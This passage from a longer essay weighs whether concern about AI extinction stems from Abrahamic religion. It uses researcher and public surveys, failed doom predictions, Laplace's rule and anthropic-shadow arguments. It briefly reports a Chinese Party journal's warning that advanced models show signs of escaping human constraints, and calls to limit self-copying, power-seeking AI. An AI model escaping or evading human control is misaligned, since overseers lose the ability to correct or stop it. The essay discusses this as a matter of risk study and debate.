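The best evidence about specialists is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, which is very close to the AI extinction claim. The median answer was 5% among researchers who took their first degree in North America or Europe,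 and 10% among those who took it in Asia.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if concern about AI extinction depended on Abrahamic culture. The people compared also had roughly equal expertise, since all had published in the same places.

The difference may not mean much. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. On a separate question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, researchers from every region gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median of 5%. Those who had studied in Asia gave "extremely good" outcomes a median of 15%, compared with 10% for those who had studied elsewhere, and expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner. They seem to expect more from AI in general. Their greater optimism is hard to explain if the idea of an AI paradise comes from Christianity.

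Asia is also only a rough stand-in for "not Abrahamic", since it includes Pakistan, Indonesia and the Philippines, and some of these researchers have probably lived in the West for years. Only 15% of the people invited took part. Some declined because of the questions, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who thought many of them took a doomer's perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If sceptics in one region refused more often than sceptics in another, the comparison would be skewed. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of bias and found none large enough to matter much.

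The figures are also three years old. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which collected 4,260 responses in the summer of 2024 and asked what worried respondents most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named aligning or controlling AI. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud. But about 65% of the respondents who named a country were in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. If a Christian culture made people dread extinction by AI whether or not it was likely, one would expect more than 3% of such a sample to put it first.

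O'Donovan and colleagues compared the worries of men and women, of people in universities and companies, and of optimists and pessimists, but not of people from different countries or religions. Their survey was only in English, and 8% of respondents worked in China.

### What the public thinks in different countries

Opinion polls cover many more countries, but most ask about AI's dangers in general. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) draws on an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets, which the company ran in July and August 2025. It reports how many members of Generation Z, the youngest adults, called the dangers of AI "very serious". These are some of the results:

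| Market | Main religious background | "Very serious" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Christian | 40% |
| India | Hindu | 40% |
| Indonesia | Muslim | 39% |
| Saudi Arabia | Muslim | 30% |
| Singapore | Mixed, with Buddhists the largest group | 30% |
| Morocco | Muslim | 20% |
| Italy | Christian | 13% |
| China | Buddhist, Taoist and folk religion | 13% |
| Thailand | Buddhist | 12% |
| Japan | Shinto and Buddhist | 12% |

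The average is 27% in the 25 markets with a mainly Christian or Muslim background and 21% in the other eight (18% without India). These are crude averages that ignore population, but a critic could find some support in the gap for the view that concern depends on Abrahamic culture.

But the gap between the two groups is small compared with the differences within each. The Christian and Muslim markets range from 13% to 40%, and the others from 12% to 40%. Knowing that a country is Christian would not help much in guessing whether its young people are as worried as Americans or as calm as Italians.

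Language may matter more than Abrahamic culture. Among eleven countries with a Christian past, between 27% and 40% of Generation Z called the dangers very serious in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada, compared with between 13% and 24% in Germany, Spain, Portugal, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and Italy. YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* reports the same division.

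Far fewer polls cover extinction. In the Western countries YouGov polled, between 9% and 16% of people put AI or robots among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while between 53% and 65% chose nuclear war. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI lowest among possible causes of extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

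In YouGov's results, Westerners also rank AI far below nuclear war, so the Chinese result isn't clear evidence of a cultural difference. A proper comparison would require asking ordinary people in countries with and without an Abrahamic tradition the same question about extinction, and there doesn't seem to be a recent poll that does this. The closest may be Ipsos' *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024), in which 35% of people across the countries polled feared significant disruption from rogue AI in the coming year, but disruption is much less severe than extinction.

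### Money, government and having heard the arguments

Even if people in Abrahamic countries were consistently more worried about AI, religion might not be the reason. Countries also differ in wealth, in trust in government, and in how much people have heard about the danger.

Wealth alone doesn't explain much of GlobeScan's pattern. Young Indians gave the same answers as young Americans, young Kenyans the same as young Australians, and young Thais the same as young Japanese. How people expect AI to affect their own prospects may matter more. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* connects Chinese enthusiasm for AI with the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and warns that in people who lived through them "optimism and fear can look identical from the outside".

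How governments talk about AI probably matters too. New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* article by Vivian Wang, citing a KPMG survey of 47 countries. In the survey, 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Wang suggests that the difference may come from how each country has used AI and what its officials and business leaders have said about it.

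Chinese optimism about AI also coexists with strong support for controlling it. In the copy of *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum, 85% of the elite students wanted the government to regulate AI. According to The Elders' *Existential threats global public attitudes*, 79% of Chinese respondents thought AI development should pause, compared with 68% in France. Someone might be calm about AI because they expect the government to stop anything dangerous. Right or wrong, that expectation would lower their estimate for premise 3, that people may be unable to correct or stop these systems, and their calm would have little to do with whether their culture is Abrahamic.

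Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports how aware people in 25 countries were of AI, how concerned they were, and whether they trusted their own country to regulate it. Such data could help separate the effects of trust and awareness from those of religion, but only India, Japan and South Korea lack a mainly Abrahamic background, and three countries are too few to separate religion from other differences between countries.

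Concern is more clearly linked to exposure to the arguments, at least among specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues warn, in discussing a similar gap, that people may think more about a danger because they already fear it.

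*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of this from an event at Harvard, where the audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5% before the event. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains much of the gap between their estimate and the researchers'. That gap is far larger than any between regions in the 2023 survey, so if a study compared cultures without matching people for interest in the subject, a difference in interest could easily be mistaken for a difference in culture.

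### People who expect the end of the world

The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues studied end-time beliefs directly in *End of world beliefs are common*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 adults in the United States, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. The questionnaire measures how soon people think the world will end, whether humans will cause it, whether God will, how much control they feel they have over it, and whether they think the end will be good. Each person then read about one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risks such as unregulated AI.

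About a third of the participants thought the world would end in their lifetime. According to Petrova's summary, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026), people who thought the end was near considered the risks more severe and were readier to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget on the problem. People who expected humans to cause the end also considered the risks more severe, but people who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures.

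These patterns remained after Billet and colleagues controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies. So end-time belief seems to be connected with how people see global dangers, as the debunking view requires. Nonreligious participants also thought the end was further away than religious participants did.

But alarm could also lead to end-time belief. Someone with no interest in scripture who is terrified of climate change may well say that the world will end soon, and would then appear in the data as both alarmed and holding an end-time belief. The study also measured what people believe now, not what they learned as children, so it can't show what happens to someone who leaves a church and becomes an AI researcher.

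The study by Billet and colleagues provides little evidence about AI in particular. If they divided the participants evenly, about 280 read about technological risks, or fewer than 50 from each religious group, and AI was only one of those risks. All the religious participants belonged to Abrahamic faiths, so the study did not compare them with Hindus or Buddhists.

People who warn about AI extinction expect humans to cause the disaster, think it would be bad, and want drastic action to prevent it. In this study, nonreligious participants were closer to this outlook than evangelicals and Muslims, who tended to expect God to end the world and something better to follow. A critic could still answer that secular people have kept the religious fear of the world ending but lost the belief that made it consoling.

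### Concern in China

Some Chinese scientists have publicly endorsed the claim that AI could cause human extinction, or a similar claim. In May 2023 Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, joined Chinese and Western colleagues in Beijing in calling for limits on AI systems that copy themselves or seek power.

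The concern has also reached the Chinese Communist Party, which is officially atheist. In November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on AI governance. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

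These examples show that some people outside Christian, Jewish and Muslim cultures take the danger seriously, but not how many do. The essay may also have had diplomatic purposes, since China wants influence over international rules for AI.

One could object that a Party journal is hardly free of Abrahamic influence, since Marxism descends from Christian eschatology, as Löwith believed. But if Marxism counts as Abrahamic, it is hard to find a country the tradition hasn't touched, and a critic who makes this objection can no longer test whether the fear depends on that tradition. Hinduism and Buddhism also complicate the comparison, since Hindus traditionally expect the present dark age to end with a last incarnation of Vishnu, and Chinese rebels more than once claimed to be preparing for Maitreya, the coming Buddha.

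### Did the idea spread through English?

A better objection is that Chinese scientists got the fear from English-speaking ones. The Center for AI Safety is in San Francisco and wrote its statement in English. Zhang earned a doctorate in the United States and worked for Microsoft for years, and Yao taught at Stanford and Princeton. AI researchers everywhere read and publish in English, so those in Grace's survey who had studied in Asia had probably encountered the same arguments as their Western colleagues. The high level of worry in English-speaking countries is also consistent with the fear spreading through English.

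A model can pick up an estimate from text alone. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the question from the 2023 survey. Kauk says that their answers probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts. The models had no religious upbringing, but their answers aren't independent evidence of danger.

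If the idea did reach China this way, the important question is why Chinese scientists accepted it. If they trusted the reputations of people like Geoffrey Hinton, their agreement adds no more evidence than that of Ben's neighbours, who had all heard about the party from the same joker. If they read the argument and found it convincing, a religious upbringing can't be what convinced them, which counts against the claim that the argument convinces only people who had one.

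The argument about AI is harder to check than a mathematical proof, so people probably defer to others to some extent, though nobody seems to have measured how much. Grace and colleagues showed researchers a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Comparing these answers by region would be a useful test, but the paper doesn't do so for this question.

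### If the fear depends on culture, so does the calm

Suppose future surveys find, as the critic expects, that people in Japan and Thailand worry less about AI extinction because they have no strong tradition of a final catastrophe. Their calm would then also have a cause unrelated to AI, so they would not be neutral observers either.

Suppose Anna's new neighbour, Carl, comes from a town where nobody told stories about mushrooms, and he assumes the white ones behind her house are safe. Neither he nor Anna has looked them up in a field guide. If Anna's fear is no evidence of poison because it came from her grandmother's stories, then Carl's lack of fear is no evidence of safety, since he simply never heard any.

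If concern about AI extinction depends on Abrahamic culture, low concern loses its value as evidence along with high concern. Anyone who cites Chinese optimism to show that Western fears are a cultural quirk has to explain why that optimism isn't a cultural quirk too.

A critic can reply that having no story about the end of the world is not a bias. Most things don't kill everyone, so a person who has never heard such prophecies sensibly starts by assuming that AI won't either. This reply may be good, but it relies on how rarely predictions of catastrophe come true, not on what people in Japan think. If that rarity justifies being calm about AI, it does so equally for people who grew up hearing prophecies.

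### What the evidence supports

Fears of AI resemble religious prophecy, even in their vocabulary. Bleich and Star (2024), in *How 'apocalypse' became a secular as well as religious idea*, collected articles containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" from three major American newspapers between 1980 and 2023. After removing those about religion and entertainment, they had 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Nuclear war dominated until the end of the Cold War, then disease and climate change overtook it, and the pandemic brought another surge of articles about disease. AI hardly appeared before 2015, but in 2023 it passed nuclear war for the first time.

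Belief in the end times can't easily explain these changes by itself, since it was common in the United States throughout. In a 2022 Pew poll that Bleich and Star cite, 39% of American adults said they were living in the end times. The word may come from religion, but events seem to determine what newspapers apply it to.

The evidence that fear of AI extinction descends from Abrahamic religion is patchier. Geraci's history makes that origin plausible for the hope of uploading minds, and some Western writers probably absorbed their picture of a final catastrophe from the same tradition. But the fear has other sources too. The writer Ben Landau-Taylor dates the belief that technology will destroy civilization to the years after 1918, and the scientific study of extinction grew out of work on fossils, asteroid impacts and nuclear winter. If Chinese researchers learned the argument for AI extinction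 risk from English books, their concern could descend partly from Christianity even if none of them had read the Bible.

The claim that concern about AI extinction depends on Abrahamic culture has the least support. The only large survey of specialists that allows a comparison by region points slightly against it. GlobeScan's figures point slightly towards it, but they cover young people's views of AI's dangers in general, and the English-speaking countries account for much of the pattern. Billet's study finds a link between end-time belief and alarm, but can't show which causes the other. All of this is consistent with religion having a weak effect on people's estimates. However, the answers of researchers who studied in Asia are hard to reconcile with an effect as strong as the one in the invented example of the civilizations, where the tradition produced concern three times in four regardless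 of the facts.

AI Impacts could learn more by asking respondents to its next survey what religion they grew up in and whether it taught them that the world would end soon.

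## What failed predictions of doom show about the next one

A critic can doubt AI warnings without any theory about religious upbringing. People have predicted the end of the world hundreds of times and the world is still here, so the next prediction will probably be wrong too. Ryan Briggs made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. He imagined a man who announces that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in two centuries but perhaps in 20 years. If people prepare, they will have heaven on earth, and if they don't, everyone may die. Briggs thought most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety had this form. He gave such claims almost no weight because the many earlier ones had all been false.

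Surveys of worried experts would not have changed his mind much. The people who study a prophecy most closely tend to believe it already, and anyone who deferred to them in the past would have been wrong.

The argument from failed predictions has an advantage over Thelot's six stages because it relies on how earlier predictions turned out, not only on how they sounded. It also supports Cegłowski's point that losing an argument to a clever believer is weak evidence that the believer is right, since intelligent people in earlier centuries also found arguments for doom convincing.

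People could take this distrust of arguments too far. One reply to Briggs pointed out that somebody who always deferred to the spread of other people's opinions would have to give Christianity about a 31% chance of being true, because roughly that share of the world's population is Christian. Briggs later said that messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong, but that this was no reason to become complacent about AI.

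### A century of technological doom

Most of the failed predictions on Thelot's list are religious, so a defender of AI warnings can fairly object that a computer scientist isn't a prophet. That objection applies less well to the failed predictions in Ben Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay, which came from people thinking about technology.

Landau-Taylor doubts that these fears came from Christian millenarianism. Millenarian movements affected their followers in much the same way, but they expected Christ to turn society into a permanent utopia, while the modern fear is that machines will destroy society. The timing doesn't fit either. Factories were changing Britain from the 1770s, and railways and electric light were changing city life from the 1860s, yet the public didn't fear that technology would end civilization. Victorian intellectuals did worry that coal would run out, but hardly anyone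 else took notice.

The fear became common only after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. If Landau-Taylor has the dates right, the First World War caused much of the fear that critics attribute to scripture, although a critic could reply that a Christian culture was ready to think this way and needed only a shock.

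Other fears followed. The last column gives Landau-Taylor's account of what happened to each.

| Feared cause | When the fear spread | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ever more powerful weapons | After 1918 | The Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War |
| Radioactive fallout | 1950s | Nobody built the "cobalt bombs" that were supposed to poison the planet |
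| Overpopulation | From 1968 | Food became more abundant |
| Exhausted resources and pollution | From 1972 | Metals and fuels became more abundant, and rich countries cleaned up |
| Nuclear winter | 1980s | Smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as the theory predicted |
| An uninhabitably hot planet | From the late 1980s | Coastal cities did not flood on schedule |

He thinks a successful fear goes through much the same stages each time. First, intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough. They are usually right; enough warming, for example, would kill everyone. Some of them then describe vividly how this could happen within a decade or two. These scenarios rest on looser assumptions, though the careful ones say that theirs is only a model. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the scenarios without the caveats. The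 public gives the disaster twenty or thirty years to arrive and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

Research on climate forecasts supports part of this account. According to *Oh Dear! Only 20 Years Left* (2024), a blog post about Rode and Fischbeck's work, people have made 79 predictions of climate doom since 1970, with the disaster an average of 20 years ahead. In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic forecasts got less attention online when they mentioned uncertainty, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. People are therefore likely to remember the least careful forecasts, which makes the scientists' record look worse than it is.

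The table also lists some predictions as failures that may not have failed. Nuclear winter was predicted to follow a large nuclear war, which has never happened, and some climate scientists still defend the prediction. Other warnings can look like false alarms because people acted on them in time. Pollution is less of a problem in rich countries partly because governments made industry clean up, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

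Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional, like the prediction of nuclear winter. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so the claim has not been tested.

Landau-Taylor advises judging each prediction on its technical merits, which puts him closer to the merits view than to Briggs. The history he recounts is a reason to demand a complete argument before believing the next prediction of doom. He thinks arguments about AI usually leave out the step from "possible in principle" to "soon". That is an objection to forecasts of when people will build a superintelligence. Someone who accepted it might expect the danger in fifty or five hundred years instead of five, and could still hold the AI extinction claim, which gives no date.

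### Putting a number on the record

A rule named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a record of successes and failures into a probability. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed. It treats every success rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely at the start, then updates on the record. The estimate is 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. Thelot's list has more than 200 predictions of the end and no successes, so the rule gives the next prediction a chance of just under 1/202, or about 0.5%.

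This is a tenth of the 5% that the median Western-educated AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey, which seems to favour the critic, but the rule assumes that the trials are independent. A preacher who names a new year after the first one passes has arguably repeated the same mistake. Many of the predictions on such a list also come from different readers of the same few books of the Bible, just as Ben's ten neighbours had all heard about the party from one joker. Someone replying to Briggs asked how many independent messianic stories there really are, and could think of little beyond Judaism and Christianity.

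If the 200 failures amount to only 10 independent trials, the rule gives 1/12, or about 8%. That is close to the estimates the critic considers too high.

Neither figure deserves much trust. With few trials, the answer depends mostly on the starting assumption, and with no trials the rule gives the end of the world an implausible 50% probability. Another common starting assumption, which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, gives about 0.25% after 200 failed predictions and 4.5% after 10.

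The record of failed predictions is only a starting point. Suppose someone finds specific evidence about AI that is 12 times more probable if the AI extinction claim is true than if it is false. They should move from 0.5% to about 6%, or from 8% to about 51%, depending on where they started. Whether the evidence deserves a likelihood ratio of 12 depends on how often false predictions of doom come with evidence that looks just as good.

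### Choosing which past cases to count

Both figures depend on grouping AI warnings with religious prophecies, which serve as the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the base rate. One reply to Briggs proposed other cases. A physicist who said in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming would have been right, as would a doctor who said in January 2020 that a new disease could spread across the world and kill millions unless the authorities immediately locked down a province.

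The same reply also mentioned the Aztecs. An adviser in 1519 could have reasoned that priests were always predicting disaster and the sun still came up every morning, so reports of strangers landing on the coast could be ignored. Two years later, the Spanish and their local allies had taken the capital. Many other societies also lost to Europeans with better weapons, and the reply suggested that these encounters might resemble one with a superintelligence at least as closely as Christian prophecy does.

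Laplace's rule gives very different estimates depending on which cases are counted. The last row below uses invented numbers because nobody seems to have counted the actual cases.

| Past cases | Trials | Came true | Chance next time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religious predictions of the end | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| The same predictions, grouped by source | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| Fears in Landau-Taylor's history | 6 | 0 | 13% |
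| Warnings that a much better-armed people would take over | 10 | 6 | 58% |

Briggs answered that he meant only claims about a godlike being whose arrival brings paradise or ruin, and that this was the natural class to start from. His critics could complain that he had defined the class by its religious features, so it was bound to contain mostly religious failures. Their own examples of atomic weapons, the pandemic and the conquest of Mexico show that warnings of enormous change sometimes come true. But humanity survived all three, so they are not enough to support the AI extinction claim.

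People had this argument long before Briggs. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complains about a critic who had put belief in an intelligence explosion among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", a class that allegedly had a 0% success rate. The economist Robin Hanson had put it in a different class and got a different forecast. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". *Multitudinous outside views* points out that deciding which events are similar requires some prior idea of similarity, so the choice of class already involves a judgement about the case.

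A reference class can also be too convenient. Every attempt to build a working aeroplane failed before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, and a sceptic could have cited a similar record against almost any invention just before it worked.

One sensible test is whether the same cause produced both the past errors and the new prediction. If Anna's grandmother wrongly condemned ten kinds of mushroom because she thought witches had cursed them, her record is a good reason to doubt her about an eleventh, but a poor reason to doubt a botanist who also says it is deadly. By this test, the 200 failed religious predictions count heavily against AI warnings only if something like religious expectation produces the warnings, and the evidence that it does is weak.

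The base-rate argument is less independent of religious ancestry than it first looks. A critic who can't show that AI fears depend on that ancestry should use Landau-Taylor's secular cases, which provide a shorter record and support a less confident conclusion. Those cases might share a cause with the fear of AI, such as the public's appetite for stories in which people are punished for the technology they make.

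Another reply to Briggs was a thought experiment in which prayers to the approaching god had started to work, companies had made billions of dollars from industrialized prayer, and the prayers were becoming more effective every year. In that case, anyone should take the prophecy seriously. This is a good reason to treat premise 1 differently from the arrival of a god, but it doesn't show that the god would be hostile.

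### Warnings that people ignored

In 2024, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responded to people who argued that AI would be safe because others had once feared coffee and coffee had turned out to be safe. He pointed out that people had worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol, the opioid OxyContin and the tension between European powers before the First World War, and that a great many had died.

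Alexander says that false alarms can serve as a rule of thumb only if someone shows that they are more common than dangers people ignored. He thinks nobody has shown this, and perhaps nobody could.

He also points out that how someone found an example matters. A person looking for reasons why Russia will win its war in Ukraine will certainly find one, such as good tanks, so learning that they found it is almost no evidence. Likewise, everyone already knew that some past fears were mistaken, so another example adds little. Alexander admits that his own side uses such examples too. Stuart Russell, for instance, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows only that experts are sometimes wrong about what is impossible.

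Alexander's objection works well against the argument about coffee, but less well against Briggs. Tobacco and leaded petrol, which are on his list of ignored dangers, did great harm without threatening to kill everyone. If the question is how often warnings of *human extinction* have come true, his list contains no examples either.

An essay from October 2025 went further than Alexander and argued that many of the mocked prophets of doom were right. Weaving machines did put textile workers out of work. Kings feared that coffee houses would foster revolution, and coffee houses did help revolutionaries organize. Socrates feared that writing would weaken people's memories, and few people today can recite an epic poem. According to the essay, these changes were worth it overall, but the people who gave the warnings might disagree, since they valued things that later generations gave up without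 much regret.

One critic complained that the essay had picked its cases by hand, and offered other examples. Believers had expected the Rapture just the month before, some people had expected the Y2K computer bug to cause mass death, and opponents of gay marriage had said it would lead to legal bestiality. The complaint is fair, but it applies to the critic's list too. A better study would draw warnings at random from a source such as old newspapers, and decide what counted as coming true before looking up what happened. Someone would still have to decide how to score a warning like the one about Y2K, because programmers spent years working to prevent the disaster.

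The essay also doesn't distinguish warnings that an old way of life will be lost from warnings that everyone will die. A person who is very good at predicting the first can be hopeless at predicting the second. The essay's examples might make readers take more seriously the fear that AI will eliminate people's jobs or weaken their ability to write, but they have little bearing on extinction.

### Safe doses and the next dose

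Alexander's other objection concerns repeated warnings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, also from 2024, he imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens with 250 mg and then 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

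The doctor never made a false prediction, because a dose that may be dangerous can still turn out to be safe. Alexander thinks critics of AI regulation made the same mistake as the patient when they pointed out that safety advocates had worried about earlier, smaller models that turned out to be harmless.

A safe outcome is still some evidence about the risk, and its strength depends on the warning. Suppose a warner gives a fixed chance that each new generation of AI models will cause a catastrophe, and a sceptic says the chance is zero. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely to be right then sees ten generations pass safely.

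| Warner's chance of catastrophe per generation | Chance of ten safe generations if the warner is right | Confidence in the warner afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 47% |
| 10% | 35% | 26% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ten generations without a disaster are strong evidence against someone who was sure of one, but weak evidence against someone who gave it a 1% chance. So a critic who wants to use past warnings about AI as evidence against current fears has to find out what probability the warners gave. Many gave none, which makes their warnings hard to refute. Landau-Taylor complains that the most careful prophets speak only of possible scenarios, so nobody can ever publicly prove them wrong. But a warning that no evidence could count against also gives listeners little reason to act.

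*AI 2027* at least gave some dates. After its title misled people, the team explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI as generally capable as people, and that their median estimates had ranged from 2028 to 2032. If 2027 passes without such a system, that will weaken their forecast somewhat but not refute it.

Alexander accepts that his defence doesn't cover everyone. His example is Penny Panic, who says before every election that one party will abolish elections if it wins. The chance of this doesn't rise with each election, so after enough ordinary ones people should stop listening to her. The doctor's case is different because every drug becomes poisonous at some dose, and the risk rises with each increase. Alexander thinks AI is like the drug, since it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous, however far it advanced.

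That comparison assumes part of what the critic denies. We know that every drug has a toxic dose because pharmacologists have tested a great many drugs, but nobody has a similar record for machines more capable than people. AI very plausibly becomes able to do serious harm at some level of ability, if only because criminals would use it. The conclusion that at some level it would kill everyone or take control for good needs a further argument, which premises 2 to 4 make up.

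A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked when someone who wrongly believes that a disaster is inevitable should stop believing it. The table suggests that someone whose theory puts the risk at 1% per generation should give up the theory very slowly, while someone whose theory says the risk rises steeply should give it up faster as safe generations pass. A theory that is compatible with any number of safe generations makes no prediction about the next one.

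### The disasters that nobody could record

Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure". If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to add it to Thelot's list. So anyone who counts such predictions will find that all of them failed, even if they had been likely to come true.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to Briggs, argues that the record of failed predictions should not reassure us. For all we know, it says, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job". The argument relies on the anthropic shadow, a proposed bias in risk estimates that arises because no one is left to record a catastrophe that kills everyone.

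*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses a simple model of a huge volcanic eruption to show how survivors can underestimate a risk. The chance of an eruption in a given period is 50%, and people have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 2,000 such planets, the volcano erupts on 1,000, and people survive on only 100 of those. Nothing happens on the other 1,000. That leaves 1,100 planets with people on them, and only 100 of those, about 9%, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

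The deadlier the event, the larger this factor becomes. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had similarly argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival can't show that planet-destroying accidents of physics are rare, because observers always live in places that have escaped them. They used the Earth's age instead. If such accidents were common, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they estimated that such accidents happen less than once in a billion years.

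People have survived ten centuries since anyone first considered the question. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, the probability of surviving that long was 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. If the risk is 50%, the probability was about 0.1%. Someone who updates in the ordinary way should therefore favour the 1% theory over the 50% theory by roughly 900 to 1.

But suppose that people asking the question can take their survival for granted, because only survivors can ask it. Under both theories, they are then certain to look back on ten centuries without an extinction. The ten centuries therefore favour neither theory, and someone who started out undecided between 1% and 50% should stay undecided.

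### The blue tile and the loaded gun

A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* used a coin and a tile to argue against the anthropic shadow. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times. The tile starts out blue, and each time the coin lands heads there is some chance that the person paints it red. People whose tiles are still blue at the end have seen fewer heads, on average, than the coin's true bias would suggest, just as surviving planets have seen fewer eruptions. The commenter's argument implies that these people still should not raise their estimates of how often the coin lands heads.

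Adjusting the estimate for the colour of the tile would be a mistake, because someone who has counted the heads can learn nothing more about the coin from the tile. A blue tile does mean that the count is probably lower than usual for that coin. But a blue tile is also more likely if the coin rarely lands heads, and the two effects cancel exactly. The best estimate is still the share of heads that the person saw.

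The person defending the shadow replied that a dead observer is different from a red tile, because nobody can observe being dead. They imagined an assassin who kills everyone about to see too many heads, so any survivor who knew about the assassin would know their count was biased. The commenter agreed that the survivors' counts would be too low on average. But they asked why learning that you are alive should change your estimate if learning that your tile is blue does not, and neither convinced the other.

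A longer post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, illustrates the problem with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, put it to your head, pull the trigger and live. Your survival is strong evidence that you picked the safer gun, so an observer betting on the outcome would strongly advise you to keep it for a second round. If survival were no evidence, you would have no reason to prefer it to the other gun. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, because about half of them picked the safer one. Players who swap are certain to use the dangerous gun once, and survive both rounds about one time in a thousand.

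The same reasoning decides between the two theories, at least in a simple case. If 1,000 planets have a 1% risk per century and another 1,000 have a 50% risk, about 904 of the first group and one of the second will survive ten centuries. A survivor who doesn't know which group their planet is in should be almost certain it is in the first.

The anthropic shadow has a better defence, which assumes a huge number of inhabited planets. Suppose a million planets all face the same extinction risk. Even if the risk were 50% per century, nearly a thousand would survive ten centuries, so somebody would be there to look back on a safe history whether the risk was high or low. If you think of yourself as one of the people alive after ten centuries, on whatever planet, your safe history is no evidence about the risk.

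*Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that this works only with that narrow comparison group. If your comparison group is instead everyone who ever lives on those planets, including people in the first century, then finding yourself in the tenth is more surprising when few planets get that far, so survival is evidence again. Bostrom himself has argued that such conclusions are scientifically respectable only when they don't depend much on the choice of comparison group, and the anthropic shadow does badly by that standard.

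The most thorough published criticism is Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth and so has no reason to take the survival of Earthlings for granted. If she reads the Earth's history and finds a few eruptions but none that wiped out the Earthlings, she should conclude that eruptions are about as common as the record suggests. Jack, who lives on Earth, has read the same history and knows that Jill exists. The only relevant thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no way this bears on volcanoes, so Jack should reach the same estimate.

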